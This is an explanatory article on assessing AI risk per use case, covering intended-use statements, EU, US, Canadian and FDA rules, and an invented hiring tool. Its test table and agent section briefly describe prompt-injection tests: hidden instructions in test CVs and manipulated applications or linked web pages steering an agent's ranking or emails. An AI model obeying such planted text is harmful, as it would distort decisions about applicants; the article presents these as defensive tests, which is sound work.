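# Context-specific AI risk assessment: documenting intended use and setting trust milestones across a project's phases

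## What context-specific AI risk assessment is and who requires it

Context-specific AI risk assessment means evaluating the risks of an AI system in a particular use, including who uses it, on whom, in what setting, and what happens when it makes a mistake. For each use, an assessor writes down what the system is for, identifies who could be harmed, and decides which safeguards are needed. Organisations do this in addition to testing the underlying model, the trained component that many products may share.

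Risk is assessed separately for each use because the same model can pose different risks in different uses. Suppose a public employer licenses a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for two tasks. In the first, staff ask it for first drafts of internal notes. The person who asked for the draft sees any mistake and knows the subject well enough to fix it. In the second, the model summarises and ranks job applications. A mistake here affects an applicant who never sees the summary, and a recruiter who reads only the top twenty applications won't see who was wrongly ranked below them. A tendency to mark down careers with gaps would hardly matter in notes about a budget meeting, but in hiring it could amount to unlawful discrimination against women returning from maternity leave.

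Regulators separate uses in much the same way. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the EU statute as a set of rules about specific uses of AI and gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the head of the US government's human-resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, analysed the drafting of job announcements separately from the ranking of candidates, although one general-purpose model could do both.

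Some risks come from the model itself, such as a security hole or a tendency to make up facts, and can appear in every product built on it. It would be wasteful for each user to discover these problems separately, which is one reason the AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. But testing the model alone cannot show whether it is good enough for a given job, because the required standard depends on the job. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) recommends that accuracy figures always come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Assessing each use separately creates more paperwork, since an organisation with two hundred uses of one model has, in principle, two hundred assessments to do. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation,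 Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, therefore allows US federal agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

### Terms

Laws and frameworks use overlapping vocabularies. The table gives one meaning for each term and an illustration from the invented employer's hiring tool.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented hiring tool |
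|---|---|---|
| Use case | One AI system applied to one task in one setting; the unit that an assessor examines | Summarising and ranking applications for this employer's vacancies |
| Intended use | The documented task, users, affected people, setting and limits of a system; EU law calls the provider's version the "intended purpose" | Recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read first |
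| Foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended use that one can reasonably expect from how people behave | A busy recruiter rejects everyone below rank 30 unread |
| Provider and deployer | The provider develops a system or puts it on the market; the deployer uses it in its own work | At first sight, the software company and the employer |
| Trust element | A quality the system may have to show, such as fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency or human oversight; frameworks also speak of principles or characteristics | Fair treatment of applicants with career gaps |
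| Impact assessment | A documented analysis of who a use case could affect, how badly and how likely, and what the organisation will do about it | A file on the harm a wrong summary could do to an applicant, and the checks against it |
| Risk tier | The level of scrutiny that an organisation or a law assigns to a use case, which decides the safeguards it must meet | A higher tier than the note-drafting use |
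| High-impact AI | The US federal tier for uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | The tier to consider if the employer were a US agency |
| Trust milestone | A planned decision point at which stated evidence decides whether a project continues, changes or stops | The decision to let recruiters see live rankings |
| Exit criterion | The result that a project must show before it may pass a milestone | A maximum gap in rank between applications that differ only in a career break |
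| Silent evaluation | Running a system on live cases without letting its output affect anyone | The tool ranks real applications while recruiters work without seeing the ranks |
| Reassessment trigger | A date, change or event that reopens an earlier approval | The supplier replaces the underlying model |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards and that a named person accepts | The head of recruitment signs for a known rate of faulty summaries |

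A deployer can become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the invented employer could do that by using a general-purpose assistant to screen job applications. The original supplier must then cooperate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, specifies that this means providing, where relevant, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Once these rules apply, an employer whose supplier has set that condition could have a provider's obligations without access to the original provider's documents.

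### The phases of a project

An AI project usually begins with a *concept* phase, in which someone proposes a use and asks whether AI suits it. In *design and data*, the team decides what the system will take in and put out, and which records to use for building and testing it. In *development*, the team builds the system, which for a bought language model may just mean writing instructions and connecting the model to the organisation's files. In *testing*, the team then tries the system on cases that have no real consequences. In a *pilot*, a small group uses it for actual work under limits, and *deployment* extends it to everyone it is meant for. *Operation* covers the months or years that follow, during which the supplier may update the model and staff may find new uses for it. In *retirement*, the organisation switches the system off and decides which records to keep.

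In practice, projects return to earlier phases, and a deployer who buys a finished product sees little of the first few. Much of that deployer's early work is therefore asking the supplier questions. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* lists several questions to ask before signing a contract, including whether the supplier has tested for differences in performance across demographic groups and, for a language model, how often and under what conditions it makes things up.

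Teams also revisit earlier phases once a system is in operation. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which covers a system from when a use is first identified to its retirement, warns that there is "no 'final version' to validate against". Teams may therefore need to reassess risks after an update to the underlying model, and after the Alpha and Beta releases, the British civil service's names for a prototype and for a trial version with real users.

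"Trust milestone" has no single standard definition. Organisations also call these decision points gates, stage gates or checkpoints, and some rules require one without naming it. For example, the Executive Office of the President requires the impact assessment to be completed before a high-impact use is deployed. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must comment on it, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. This process works as a milestone. A review meeting, whatever its title, is a milestone only if it can change or stop the project.

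### Where the practice came from

Most elements of context-specific AI risk assessment predate the current interest in AI. Medical-device regulators have long based their controls on intended use. The same software can be a wellness product or a medical device depending on what its maker claims it does, and that claim determines the evidence the maker must produce. Bank supervisors contributed model validation. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to check their models against their business uses, and to have people independent of the developers do so. Under the definition NIST takes from the quality standard ISO 9000, validation requires proof that a product meets the requirements of a "specific intended use or application", so a product can be validated only for a particular use.

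Impact assessment has a separate origin in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Privacy officials adapted the form to personal data, and since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. AI assessment follows both in requiring the analysis before the decision it should inform and in considering people who neither build nor buy the system.

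AI ethics supplied the list of values, in principles that governments, companies and expert groups published in large numbers around 2019. These included principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission's expert group on AI. The principles broadly agreed on values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. They gave project teams much less guidance on how fair a given tool had to be, towards whom, and on what evidence, although the Commission's group did attach a trial checklist. NIST's framework takes more account of how a tool will be used. Under the framework, the characteristics of trustworthy AI rarely all matter in every setting, and people have to choose the measures and thresholds for each case.

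### Who requires it, and with what force

The EU has the broadest statute, though most of its duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Annex III uses include employment. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

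The delay also covers the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private deployers must carry out before using most Annex III systems. The same amendment made the assessment easier to complete. Deployers may now reuse or refer to the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire template.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If the invented employer were in the EU and put its ranking tool into service in spring 2027, the high-risk duties would apply only when the tool's design changed significantly or on 2 August 2030, whichever came first. The 2030 deadline would apply because the employer is a public authority, and a private employer that kept its tool unchanged would have no deadline. Both would already have to follow the Act's first prohibitions, which have applied since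 February 2025 and cover emotion recognition in workplaces, as well as data protection and equality law, which apply regardless of the Act's timetable.

In the United States, OMB memo M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not private companies. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a 2024 memo from the previous administration. Agencies had 365 days to document minimum practices for high-impact uses, including the impact assessment, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline, according to the trade outlet FedScoop. The memo does not cover national security systems, and its minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and still applies the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive individual requirements with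 a written justification.

M-25-21 was still the governing memo in late August 2026, when Kupor issued the hiring guidance. The guidance gives the personnel office's view of how M-25-21 applies, and M-25-21 prevails where the two conflict. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening and hiring as presumed high-impact purposes, but an agency can document why a particular tool is not high-impact. Kupor's reading would allow this for many hiring tools.

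Canada had binding rules earlier than either. It launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even systems that only support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists hiring a person into the public service as an example, so a Canadian department could not keep the invented tool outside the directive merely by leaving the final choice to a recruiter.

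The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before a system goes into production, then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Outsiders can compare the published answers with the system they encounter, which they could not do if the assessment were kept in an internal file.

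British policy mixes guidance with narrower legal duties. The risk toolkit of September 2026 is, in its own terms, a starting point for teams, and the ethics framework, which the UK government last updated in December 2025, is also guidance. The framework also refers to separate obligations. Public bodies must comply with the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires them to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics, and must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. Central departments, and the arm's-length bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public, must also publish records of algorithmic tools used in decision-making. A UK department with the invented hiring tool would face several partial assessments, each with its own legal basis, and would have to combine them into one view of the use case.

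Australia has come closer to placing a single duty on its federal agencies. The second version of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025 and phases in a requirement for agencies to assess the impact of AI uses that meet its criteria.

For everyone else the main texts are voluntary. NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, mainly for private organisations, and users may adopt as much of it as their resources allow. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC followed with ISO/IEC 42005:2025, which gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an AI impact assessment but sets no requirements for certification. Its companion ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a standard for managing AI across an organisation, does set certification requirements, including an impact assessment process. A company seeking that certification therefore has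 to do the kind of work ISO/IEC 42005 describes, even where no law requires it.

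## Writing down what the system is for

An assessor can judge a system's intended use only if someone has described it. This description, called the statement of intended use, often needs only a page or two. The system's future owner should write it in the concept phase, before anyone builds or buys anything, because the risk tier depends on it and testers later base their test cases on it.

Suppose the project team at the hypothetical public employer begins with one line: "The tool uses AI to support recruitment." No test result could contradict it. The line could describe software that drafts job advertisements or software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications, and it would still be true if the tool ranked applicants at random. A usable statement has about a dozen fields, each giving a tester something to check.

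### What the statement contains

The first field describes the problem and how staff handle it today, without mentioning AI. Writing "we need an AI ranking tool" instead of "applicants wait a month to hear from us" would commit the team to one remedy before it had considered others. NIST's *Map*, the part of its online playbook that deals with context, advises teams to look for alternatives without AI, or without any new technology, that would give more trustworthy results. In the invented case, most of the delay might come from managers agreeing on interview dates, and reading applications faster would then change little. Or many applicants might lack a required licence, which a yes/no question on the form would reveal. The team should record why it rejected each alternative. In its framework, NIST expects this early work to support a first decision on whether to go ahead, and the playbook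 adds that a team may consider stopping if the risks are too difficult to map.

The next field states the task as a verb and an object, such as "summarise applications", "rank applications" or "flag missing documents". "Screening" is too vague because it can mean sorting, scoring or rejecting. The inputs field lists everything the model receives and anything the team deliberately withholds, such as answers to equality-monitoring questions. The outputs field gives the form of the result, which matters because a rank from 1 to 150 suggests more precision than three broad bands. With a bought language model, the team's written instructions to the model also belong here because they determine what counts as a good application.

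Users are the people who operate the system, and the statement should say what they must learn before they get access. Affected people are those the output has consequences for, whether or not they know the system exists. This field is more useful if it names groups for whom the tool may work badly, such as applicants who write in a second language, instead of just listing "applicants". The setting covers volume, time pressure, language and surrounding software. A recruiter with 300 applications and a deadline will treat a ranking differently from one with 30 applications and plenty of time.

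The next field, what a person does with the output, needs the most care. "A recruiter reviews the ranking" could describe an hour's reading or a single click. The statement should specify whether the recruiter reads the original application, whether they see the rank before forming a view, and how they overrule it. The playbook suggests tracing a change in the model through to its consequences, such as how many candidates get a job interview. In the US federal system, this field also provides the facts for deciding whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. It has less effect on legal status in the EU. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* that, under the European Commission's draft reading, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's intended purpose.

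Excluded uses are the ones the owner forbids. Foreseeable misuse is what people may do anyway, and the entry should name the pressure that would lead them to it. The playbook borrows the medical term "off-label", which means prescribing a drug outside its approved purpose. It warns organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse widely deployed tools, whatever anyone intended. An exclusion without a technical block or check relies on every user having read it.

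The team needs a baseline for the expected benefit, so it has to measure the current process in the same units before the tool arrives, because staff change how they work once they have it. The baseline should cover quality as well as speed. For example, if two experienced recruiters reading the same applications disagree on one shortlisting decision in five, that figure helps a manager judge how often a tool can acceptably disagree with them.

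Finally, a named person signs and dates the statement. That person should have the authority to switch the system off and should be accountable for its results. The signer cannot be the supplier's account manager, and a committee is a poor choice.

### The full statement for the invented tool

The table gives the complete statement for the invented employer's tool. All of its facts and figures are invented.

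| Field | Statement | Test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and current handling | Applicants for clerical posts wait 21 working days for an interview decision, 14 of them while recruiters get through the reading. Recruiters read every application, at about 6 minutes each | Time each step on past vacancies; if reading is not the main delay, drop the project |
| Alternatives to AI | Yes/no questions on required qualifications would remove about one application in ten, which is too few | Add the questions to ten vacancies and measure the reading that remains |
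| Task | Summarise each application and rank all applications for a vacancy against its published criteria | Check summaries against the originals for omissions and inventions; compare ranks with those of a recruiter panel |
| Inputs and outputs | In: form and CV, without name, age, photograph or equality-monitoring answers. Out: a rank and a 150-word summary that links each claim to its source passage | Search the model's input for withheld data; hide instructions to the model in test CVs and see whether the rank moves |
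| Users and training | Twelve recruiters who have completed a half-day course on faulty summaries | Plant errors in practice summaries and count how many each recruiter catches |
| Affected people | About 9,000 applicants a year, including people with career gaps, people writing in a second language, and disabled people whose CVs have unusual layouts | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in one of these respects and compare their ranks |
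| Setting | Clerical vacancies with about 150 applications each, all in English | Run the tool on past vacancies of that size and on the largest one |
| What a person does with the output | The recruiter opens and reads every application, in rank order, and records a reason for each decision | Log which applications recruiters open and for how long |
| Excluded uses | Automatic rejection; senior posts; internal promotions | Attempt each one and confirm that the software blocks it |
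| Foreseeable misuse | Under deadline pressure, a recruiter rejects everyone below rank 30 unread | Count rejections of unopened applications, by rank |
| Expected benefit and baseline | Reading time falls from 6 minutes to 4, or from 900 hours a year to 600. Strong applicants hear within a week. Agreement between recruiters on shortlists stays at or above today's 80% | Measure all three in the pilot, including time spent correcting summaries |
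| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can switch the tool off | Switch it off during a live vacancy and see whether work continues |

Writing this out reveals a conflict that was not visible in the one-line version, because the tool is supposed to cut reading time by a third while recruiters still read every application. Both are possible if the links in the summaries take recruiters quickly to the passages that matter. But recruiters would also save the same 300 hours if they stopped opening the applications near the bottom, and a pilot that measured only time would count this misuse as a success. Testers therefore need to examine the reading times together with the log of opened applications.

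The statement also gives reason to question whether the ranking is needed. If recruiters open every application, the ranking only changes the order, so its one benefit is that strong applicants hear back sooner. A team that did not value this could keep the summaries, drop the ranking and remove much of the risk to applicants at the bottom of the list. The hypothetical employer keeps the ranking because other employers tend to hire its best applicants while its recruiters are still reading. An assessor can see that choice in the statement and may disagree with it.

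### Three official definitions

EU law, the NIST framework and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each have a version of this idea, but following any one version would not produce the whole table.

Article 3 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for a system, including the setting and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. So if a supplier advertises in its slides that a system will "find your best hires", ranking candidates is arguably part of the intended purpose even if the manual never mentions it, and buyers have reason to keep a copy of the slides.

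The definition leaves out the deployer, so the hypothetical employer's plans for using the tool are not part of the intended purpose unless the employer is also the provider. The definition also does not require a baseline, an expected benefit or a reason for using AI.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems (*Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the Act). What counts as misuse therefore depends on how the provider has written the purpose. Rejecting applicants without reading their applications is misuse if the stated purpose has recruiters reading every application, but it is much harder to call misuse if the stated purpose is "supporting recruitment decisions".

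The MAP function of NIST's framework lists what an organisation should understand and document, rather than giving a single definition. It covers more ground than the other two. Its entries include the types of users and their expectations, the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee the output, the financial and non-financial costs of errors, and the scope of the application. It sets no standard of precision, so an organisation could complete every entry with answers as vague as "HR staff" for users and "greater efficiency" for benefits. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps. It is now revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so teams that base a template on the current numbering will probably have to change it.

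The FDA's term, "context of use", is the most precise of the three about how much a decision depends on the model. The agency explains it in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The company first writes down the question the model will help answer. It then states the model's role, meaning what the model does, and its scope, which in the draft's examples means whether the company answers the question using the model alone or together with other evidence.

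Two hypothetical cases in the draft show how a model's scope affects its risk rating. In the first, a drug under development can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. It would rely on the model alone to decide who leaves. In the second, a model uses images to check that vials of an injectable drug hold the right volume, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would be serious in both cases, but the FDA rates the model risk as high in the first and medium in the second, because the manufacturer's measurements provide a separate check.

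The same two entries, role and scope, work well for hiring, which the guidance does not cover. The hypothetical tool's role is to summarise and rank applications. Its scope depends on whether the recruiter reads the original application before deciding. If recruiters stop doing so, the context of use has changed, even with the same software.

The definition of context of use leaves out most of the other fields, including users' training, excluded uses, misuse, expected benefit and an owner. The guidance also does not apply to drug discovery, or to internal work such as drafting a regulatory submission if that work does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

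The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after publication. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and even a final version would contain recommendations, not requirements. *DIA* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report from an industry conference that June, quoted FDA official Anindita Saha as saying that the agency's drug and biologics centres had already received over 1,000 submissions with AI elements. Saha also said that companies commenting on the draft wanted "practical examples and practical use cases", which suggests that even specialists with two worked examples found a context of use hard to write.

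### Narrow and broad statements

A narrow statement is easy to test. If the hypothetical tool is only for clerical vacancies in English, with one application form and one version of the model, the team can collect past applications of exactly that kind and test the tool on them. But a narrow statement soon goes out of date. Within months a manager will want to use the tool for technicians' posts, or the supplier will replace the model. The team must then reopen the assessment, and if this happens every few weeks, people will start to ignore the document, including the uses it rules out.

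A broad statement of intended use lets a team skip that work because almost any new use already fits it. It also leaves testers without a typical case from which to build a test set. For "supporting HR decisions", they can't even set a single maximum error rate, because a rate that is acceptable for drafting job advertisements could be unacceptable for ranking people.

Describing a system's purpose broadly may also have legal consequences for providers in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples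 or product positioning promoted it. Limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Commission published the draft in May 2026, it planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

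A narrow statement of intended use that allows for some planned changes is usually better. American medical device regulation has a precedent, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes modifications in advance so that it can make them without a new application each time. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The invented employer could similarly add an annex that lists the posts covered and the test that a new type of post must pass before the head of recruitment adds it.

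A workable rule is that two uses can share a statement if the same test cases and pass mark would suit both. Clerical posts at two pay grades that use the same form and similar criteria would probably qualify. Nursing posts would need a separate statement, because professional registration matters and career breaks follow a different pattern. Under this rule, recruitment would need more than one statement, but far fewer than one per vacancy.

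### General-purpose models and agents

The maker of a general-purpose language model cannot list everything customers will do with it, so its account of intended use will be broad or incomplete. Medical device regulators have run into the same problem. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices built with generative AI. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health-law firm Hall Render, the risks the FDA identified included unclear boundaries of intended use. Companies that build on someone else's model may also be unable to see how its maker trained and evaluated it, or when it changes.

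The FDA's paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, places responsibility for evaluating the finished device on its manufacturer. As Covington explains, an evaluation of the underlying model does not replace this. To help with the missing information, the agency suggested a voluntary file in which a model's developer could describe the model to the FDA, and which device makers could refer to with permission. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. The agency took comments on it until 19 October 2026.

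An employer that adapts a general-purpose assistant for hiring is in a similar position to the device maker. It chooses the instructions, the files and the people, so only the employer can fill in most of the fields in the table. The tool's design can help keep its use within the statement. An open chat window lets a recruiter ask which applicants seem likely to start a family, but a tool that accepts one application and returns a summary in a fixed format makes that question much harder to ask. The narrower tool also leaves the team far fewer possible uses to describe and test.

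In the EU, the employer's statement also affects who has the provider's duties, since Article 25 of the AI Act can shift them to a deployer that repurposes a system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its general-purpose assistant, Copilot. If someone at a company then used Copilot to screen CVs, this would count as changing the system's purpose for that company. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told the publication that the provisions could be a "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

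A single employee using a chatbot to assess CVs could raise the problem, though it is less clear whether one breach of company policy would make the employer a provider. Most staff will never open the project file, so the exclusion also belongs in the employer's general rules on AI.

The Commission's draft complicates this, because the supplier's own wording could determine who the provider is. Suppose the invented employer's supplier rules out hiring in its contract, sales pages and examples. An employer that ranks applicants anyway has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. If the supplier instead advertises the assistant for "every HR task", then on the Commission's reading the system would already be high-risk when the employer bought it. Article 25's rule on repurposing covers only systems that were not high-risk before, so the supplier would be the provider and the employer a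 deployer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may change this. Until then, a buyer should read the supplier's exclusions before writing its own statement, and ask for written confirmation that the supplier supports the planned use.

The statement needs to be longer for an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. Suppose the invented employer upgrades its tool to book interviews and email applicants as well. The outputs field must now list actions: which records the agent may read, which it may change, which messages it may send without approval, and when it must stop and ask a person. Testers can then try to make the agent exceed those limits. For instance, they might include an application with a link to the applicant's personal website and check whether the agent follows the link and lets what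 it finds there affect the ranking.

Agents that share the work of one task still have a single use case. One agent might extract qualifications, another score them and a third draft invitations, and none of these steps would look much like a hiring decision by itself. In *European Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Classification*, the AI-governance company Enzai reads the Commission's draft as treating agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single high-risk system. This is a company's interpretation of a draft, but there is also a practical reason to write a single statement of intended use for all the agents. If the first agent overlooks a qualification gained abroad, the second will score the applicant too low, and a tester who checks only the scoring agent will find that it scored its input correctly.

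American device regulators have not settled how to treat agents either. According to Covington, the FDA proposes no separate framework for them in its discussion paper and asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight. In the meantime, a deployer can enforce part of its statement of intended use through software permissions. For example, if the invented employer's agent has no access to the mail system, it cannot email a rejection, even if its instructions or a manipulated CV lead it to try.

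## Deciding how much scrutiny a use needs

Once the owner has signed the statement of intended use, someone has to decide how closely to examine the use before it goes ahead. Checking summaries for invented facts, comparing matched applications and bringing in an outside reviewer can take months. If an organisation demanded all of this for a tool that drafts meeting notes, staff would soon use such tools without telling anyone. Organisations therefore sort uses into risk tiers and require more safeguards for the higher ones.

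A team whose tool is placed in too high a tier does unnecessary work and will probably complain. If the tier is too low, the team skips the tests that might have exposed the error, and the applicants or patients who bear the consequences usually don't know that anyone chose a tier.

The EU assigns a tier by comparing the use with a list, the United States by judging how much a decision depends on the AI's output, and Canada by scoring a questionnaire that departments complete.

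### Comparing the use with a list

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex lists only particular uses as high-risk. In employment, these include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. AI in regulated products such as medical devices qualifies as high-risk under separate criteria.

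Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider first compares the system's intended purpose with the listed uses. If the purpose matches one, the system is high-risk unless the provider can show that one of four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. The Commission wants providers to read these exceptions narrowly. The examples below come from the draft.

| Exception | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
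|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
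| A task that prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for that claim |

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exceptions, so checking for profiling first saves time. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from the groups. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its past pattern, which could fall under the third exception. But the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which makes it high-risk.

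The hypothetical employer's tool is high-risk under this method. The Commission's draft classifies a very similar product as high-risk because its candidate rankings are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override them. Ranking applicants by how well they meet a job's criteria is also profiling, so no exception could apply.

The answer is less clear if the employer keeps the summaries and drops the ranking. Under the draft, converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparation, but assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job description cannot. A 150-word summary leaves out most of a CV, and if the model uses the selection criteria to choose what to keep, it is arguably assessing fit. A summary that reproduced the same facts about every applicant in a fixed order would more plausibly qualify for the exception.

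The list's main advantage is that a team can't easily argue its way out of it, but it can include only harmful uses that somebody has already thought of. Annex III covers only the uses it names, and adding one takes a formal legal act. An organisation that adopts the list for its own purposes should add other uses that worry it and review those additions each year.

### Asking what role the output plays

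US federal agencies also start with a list. M-25-21, from the Executive Office of the President, presumes that fifteen categories of use, including hiring, are high-impact. An official then decides whether the presumption holds. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to employment, or health and safety. An official who concludes that a presumed use isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and that officer can reverse the conclusion at any time.

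Most of the disagreement is about the phrase "principal basis", which isn't in the memo's list of definitions. The wording is "a" principal basis, so a decision could have more than one. A use can also be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't rule out high impact just by showing that a person signs off.

In the August 2026 hiring guidance, Kupor proposes judging whether AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision by asking what justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work, the output is generally not a principal basis, because the official's own review justifies the result. For example, a rejection recorded as "licence expired in March, see page 2 of the application" would be justified even if no AI had been used, whereas one recorded as "ranked 84th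 of 150" is justified only by the AI's output.

Under Kupor's test, a summary of an application is typically not a principal basis if it points to the underlying documents, the official reads the whole package, and the official can reach the same result from the originals. For ratings and rankings, an official must also be able to trace each score back to the applicant's own answers and to the crediting plan (the agency's scoring guide for the vacancy) to check how the AI arrived at it. If nobody can check this, the use is likely to be high-impact even if a human certifies the score. A use is also likely to be high-impact if officials merely approve what the AI produces, whatever the written procedure requires.

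In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the office's chief information officer, Starr, said that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and Starr argued that the delay harms applicants, managers and taxpayers. In Starr's view, the job requirements and the résumé determine whether an applicant meets the minimum qualifications, and AI that highlights the relevant lines of the résumé only helps the official find them.

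In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that they let a tool significantly affect an outcome and still stay outside the high-impact tier. The most striking case was the evaluation of job applicants, since summaries and recommendations would logically have "a pretty big bearing" on who gets the job. Under M-25-21, an agency that classifies such a tool as not high-impact doesn't have to test it before deployment, assess its impact or monitor it for harm.

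Kupor and Anex-Ries agree that the high-impact label does not forbid a use, but they disagree about whether an official's review makes the extra safeguards unnecessary. Kupor's test is reasonable in principle, but an agency has to apply it before it knows how officials will behave. An official who has read an AI summary can't easily show that they would have reached the same decision without it. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI output heavily sways the people who make final decisions. An agency that classifies a use as not high-impact also does not have to monitor it, although monitoring could reveal that officials had stopped reading the originals.

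Kupor's guidance partly addresses this concern. Hiring actions must remain auditable, and the suggested wording for a written determination commits the agency to revisit the determination if audits show that the human review is not working. But agencies don't have to use that wording.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Friedler told FedScoop that this is much easier to determine than whether AI is a principal basis for the decision (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Asking this would bring far more uses into the tier, probably including tools that only search a case file, so agencies would need lighter safeguards for some of them.

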